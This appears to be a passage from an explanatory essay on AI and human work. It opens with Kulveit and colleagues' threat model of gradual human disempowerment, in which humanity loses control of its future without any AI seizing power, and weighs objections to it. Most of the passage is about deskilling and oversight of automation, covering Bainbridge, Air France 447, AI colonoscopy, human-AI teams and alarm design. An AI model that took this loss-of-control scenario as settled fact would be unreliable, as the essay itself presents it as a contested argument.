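The next premise is that AI could do most of this work, and that competition will push companies and governments to let it, even if they would prefer to keep people. Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. The losses reinforce each other. For example, people who earn less have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to get laws that protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power or any dramatic advance.

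Countries that live on oil offer a partial test, because their governments need relatively little from taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but its democratic institutions were already strong. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs human police and soldiers.

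One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do well in most rich democracies because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. This is a good reason to doubt that only usefulness protects people. But today's pensioners also rely on working people who sympathise with them and who could make trouble for a government that abandoned them, so their example is less reassuring about a future in which nearly everyone's work is unneeded.

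Ownership might also replace wages. People who owned shares in the companies that run AI, or received a guaranteed part of their profits, would still have income and some power. They might also have their own AI systems to follow politics and bargain for them. Both ideas weaken the argument if governments adopt them while most people still have bargaining power. Neither happens automatically, and a payment the government can stop gives people much less power than doing work the government depends on.

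*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose influence. But if millions of people lost their jobs, companies would lose customers and governments would face angry voters, and either could slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires human influence to decline gently enough that nobody stops it, yet deeply enough that nobody can later reverse it. This is possible, but it assumes more than the claim that AI will reduce people's bargaining power.

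*Carpenter* is a small example of an institution replacing a protection that had depended on the cost of surveillance. The replacement was slow. By the time of *Jones*, 83 per cent of the police agencies in a survey of more than 70 were already using GPS to track suspects. The change also required a defendant who could challenge the evidence in court. Someone whose government gradually stops needing taxpayers has no comparable moment to object, and would have to rely on politics while it still works.

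## The work left to people

Most automated systems still need people, usually to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, argued that this leftover work can be harder than the job the machine replaced.

### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody chose to suit a person. They usually also have to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge gives separate reasons why people do this badly.

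Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster than operators can and takes more into account, the operators also can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

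Operators who only watch also lose their understanding of the current situation. Someone who runs a process by hand keeps track of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. This understanding takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time to prepare.

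Finally, skill decays without practice, particularly in the size and timing of corrections, the two quantities in the helmsman's equation. As the equation predicts, an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly good operator may set the process swinging and be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing it. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned from controlling plants by hand, which their successors would never have.

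A machine usually hands over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had little practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge supports this with other people's experiments and a few observations, such as a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

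### Air France 447

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes a crash that fits much of this argument. An Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left two copilots in the cockpit while he rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

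The copilots noticed they had lost the speed readings but did not start the procedure for that failure. The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. In less than a minute it was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. According to BEA, no display had shown an incorrect speed for more than 61 seconds.

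Fading attention is the weakest explanation here, because an alarm alerted the copilots as soon as the autopilot disconnected. But the stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. BEA suggests that they may have doubted the warning, partly because it had sounded briefly just after the disconnection. They were also overloaded rather than bored.

The loss of understanding is much clearer. BEA concludes that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had not seen how the trouble began. His colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The copilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He also probably followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot which way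 to steer, when it indicated that he should raise the nose. If so, this was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence.

Neither copilot had trained in flight to handle an aircraft manually at high altitude. They had little chance to learn this on the job, because autopilots do nearly all the flying at that altitude. Their simulator training had covered stalls only at low altitude and in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. BEA thus identified a skill the copilots had never properly acquired rather than one they had lost, which is closer to what Bainbridge feared for the operators' successors.

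Air France and Airbus blamed the pilots for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. Both companies plan to appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

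### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An AI program can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors who regularly use such a program perform without it.

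One study examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations unaided. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

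After the AI arrived, the date decided which patients got it, so assisted and unassisted patients can be compared fairly well. But the drop was measured between two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, though they could not adjust for factors they hadn't measured. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the season as another possible explanation.

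The two centres that started with the highest detection rates also had the biggest drops, which would happen anyway if their early rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skills. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In Bainbridge's terms this would be a failure of attention, and reminding the doctors might help more than retraining them.

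The closest thing to a replication found no drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

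| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their later rate looks higher than their first, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest rates did few of the later examinations. The difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, so there is no clear sign that the group gained or lost skill. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent is still within the margin of error. The study would also have missed a change in how often doctors found very small growths, which the Polish study counted. Like the Polish study, it compared different periods, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

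There is little other evidence. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* draws a reassuring conclusion from another study of doctors who used AI for a long period. The trials pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* measured detection only while the AI was on, so they don't show whether trainees had learned to work without it. A trial could settle the question by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres and comparing unassisted examinations there with those at the others over the same months.

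### Learning to program with an assistant

At least one randomised experiment has studied programmers, though it concerns learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete a task with a code library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the task only slightly sooner, and the difference could be due to chance.

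People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. The experiment also covered only one short session, so we can't infer how much a programmer would know after a year.

The weakness in finding faults is worrying because much of programmers' remaining work is reviewing AI-written code. Someone who learned the job by accepting AI's code may be badly prepared to judge it.

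### When the pair does worse than its better half

People can trust machines too much, which is called automation bias, but they can also trust them too little. Suppose a program gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person may change any of its answers. If the person corrects five of the ten errors but spoils nine of the 90 right answers, the pair gets 86 right, fewer than the program alone. A person who corrects five errors improves the result only if they spoil fewer than five right answers.

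Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 experiments of this kind, published between 2020 and 2023, for *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

The result depended mostly on whether the person or the AI was stronger. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. People who are better at a task than the AI also seem better at judging when to rely on the AI. The type of task mattered too. Pairs tended to do worse than the stronger partner alone when making decisions and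 did relatively better when creating something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

Experiments show that radiologists can give an AI's suggestions too much weight or too little. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists often gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

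Language models have produced similar results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now very old, and stronger models should make it harder for a person to add anything to a diagnosis, just as stronger chess engines made it harder for grandmasters to improve on the engines' play.

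Newer models also make it harder to compare work done with and without AI. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR repeated the experiment with later tools, and in February 2026 it reported signs that AI now saved time. But many of the programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR considered the new estimate unreliable. Their reluctance suggests that the job has changed, even if they have lost no skill.

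### Which part of the job disappears

Automating part of a job can raise or lower the pay for the work that remains. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect depends on whether the machine takes over the expert part or the routine part, because pay depends on how many people can do the remaining work. If the routine part is automated, only people with the expert skill still qualify, so pay rises and fewer people do the job. Automating the expert part lets almost anyone do the rest, so pay falls and more people do the job.

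Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine record-keeping before the same kind of software took over much of it. For accounting clerks, record-keeping was the simpler part of the job. The work left to them was mostly solving problems that needed some knowledge of accounts, so their pay rose and their numbers fell. For inventory clerks, record-keeping was the part that took the most skill. The work left to them was largely handling goods, so their pay fell and their numbers grew.

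To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American occupations across four decades. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer words, on the theory that specialised work needs specialised vocabulary. The measure is crude, but the pattern held for occupations in general. The data end before language models came into use. They also cover occupations rather than individual people, so the higher average pay of clerks who stayed leaves out those who lost their jobs.

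Automation removes the easy part of the work of Bainbridge's operators and leaves the difficult part, which should make them scarce and well paid. But they also practised by doing the easy part, so they don't fit neatly into either group. An employer who automates everything a beginner can do may rely on existing experts for years before noticing that nobody is learning to replace them.

### Tasks that multiply

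In the economists' basic model, a firm decides separately whether to automate each task. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb consider work in which the qualities of the parts multiply to give the quality of the whole, so one bad part can ruin everything else. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

For example, a consultant has six hours to produce a report, which takes research, calculation and writing. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by four, up to a maximum of 1. The client pays $800 times the product of the three qualities. The consultant divides the time equally among the tasks that no machine does.

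| Calculation done by | Hours for each remaining task | Client pays | Value of one more hour of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consultant | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| A program of quality 0.5 | 3 | $225 | $75 |
| A perfect program | 3 | $450 | $150 |

A program that calculates no better than the consultant more than doubles the payment, because it leaves more time for the other two tasks. A better program also makes careful writing more valuable, because the writing is no longer wasted on a report with bad figures. Even a program of quality 0.25, half as good as the consultant, would bring in $112.50, so it would be worth using if it cost almost nothing.

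Automating the writing as well is harder to justify, because the consultant now writes at a quality of 0.75 instead of 0.5 and would have more time than necessary if only the research remained. A writing program has to reach a quality of about 0.56 to be worth using, whereas the calculating program needed only 0.22. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that just counting the tasks in a job that a machine could do will overstate how many workers it replaces. Partial automation can raise workers' income, though this also depends on how they and their employer share the gain.

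In the model, people do a task better when they have more time for it. This assumption is plausible for research or writing but doubtful for monitoring. A pilot whose autopilot does nearly all the flying has plenty of time to watch the instruments, but doesn't watch them any better after the first half-hour.

### Practice, handovers and alarms

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. After the Air France crash, the BEA recommended regular compulsory exercises in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude.

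An hour of hand-flying in good weather may exercise the skill that pilots least need to practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation off. Their manual flying was a little rusty but mostly good enough. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

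Training also has to include surprise. The BEA criticised simulator sessions in which pilots knew roughly what would happen. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots to handle the same kinds of failure, half with predictable scenarios and half with varied, unannounced ones. The second group coped better with a new and surprising problem afterwards. The study was small, and it tested the pilots soon after training, so it isn't evidence that the benefit lasts.

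Designers of handovers have to decide how much warning to give a person, and research on self-driving cars suggests that it is easy to give too little. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took over an average of about 2.7 seconds after the car asked them to. But in a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver given ten seconds' notice will therefore usually take over in time, but may not yet be driving competently when the ten seconds are up. Bainbridge's rule for failures that develop within seconds is that the response must be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

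Another possibility is to divide the cases in advance, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, whereas normally two read every image. The radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. This result is much better than most in the 2024 meta-analysis, perhaps because the program's scores also determined where the radiologists spent their time.

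Alarms are hard to design because serious faults are rare. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the alarm goes off by mistake once in 100 hours, people will hear about a hundred false alarms for every real one and learn to ignore the alarm. A graded alarm can start quietly and intensify only as the danger grows. John Lee and colleagues (2004) compared single-stage and graded collision warnings in a driving simulator. With graded warnings, drivers kept a greater safety margin and reacted less to false alarms.

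An early stage could also reveal a problem that the machine is masking. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody notices until the controller can no longer do so. A quiet signal that the controller is compensating more than usual would give the operator time to find out why. The Air France stall warning worked in almost the opposite way. It sounded briefly at the start, when the crew might take it for a false alarm. Later, it could stop while the aircraft was still stalling, because the system treated its readings of the wings' angle as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots.

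### If the machine hardly ever fails

All these remedies take time and money, and one objection is that a reliable enough machine makes them unnecessary. Suppose an autopilot hands over to the crew once in 1,000 flights, and well-practised crews fail to cope one time in a hundred. That makes one accident in 100,000 flights. A better autopilot hands over only once in 100,000 flights, but its crews have so little practice that they fail one time in five. That makes one accident in 500,000 flights, so flying is five times safer even though crews are 20 times more likely to fail when the autopilot hands over.

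The objection is sound but incomplete. Loss of skill is a drawback of automation, but the benefits may easily outweigh it. The loss matters least where the machine can stop when something goes wrong. Hardly anyone can operate a lift by hand any more, and it doesn't matter much, because a faulty lift can stay where it is until a mechanic comes. The loss matters more on an aircraft in mid-ocean, which has to keep flying.

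For colonoscopy, the objection would be that doctors who always have AI don't need to be as good without it. If a doctor's AI was unavailable one day in a hundred, and the share of patients in whom the doctor found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points on that day, the average loss would be only 0.06 points. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals also found that AI significantly increased detection, whatever the doctor's skill.

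But in the trials, the doctors working without AI may have performed below their old standard because they had grown used to having it, which would make the AI look better than it is. At the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI arrived. Afterwards, during the same months, they found them in 25.3 per cent of patients with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent may be due to chance or to a change in the patients, but these figures give no evidence that the AI made up for any skill the doctors had lost.
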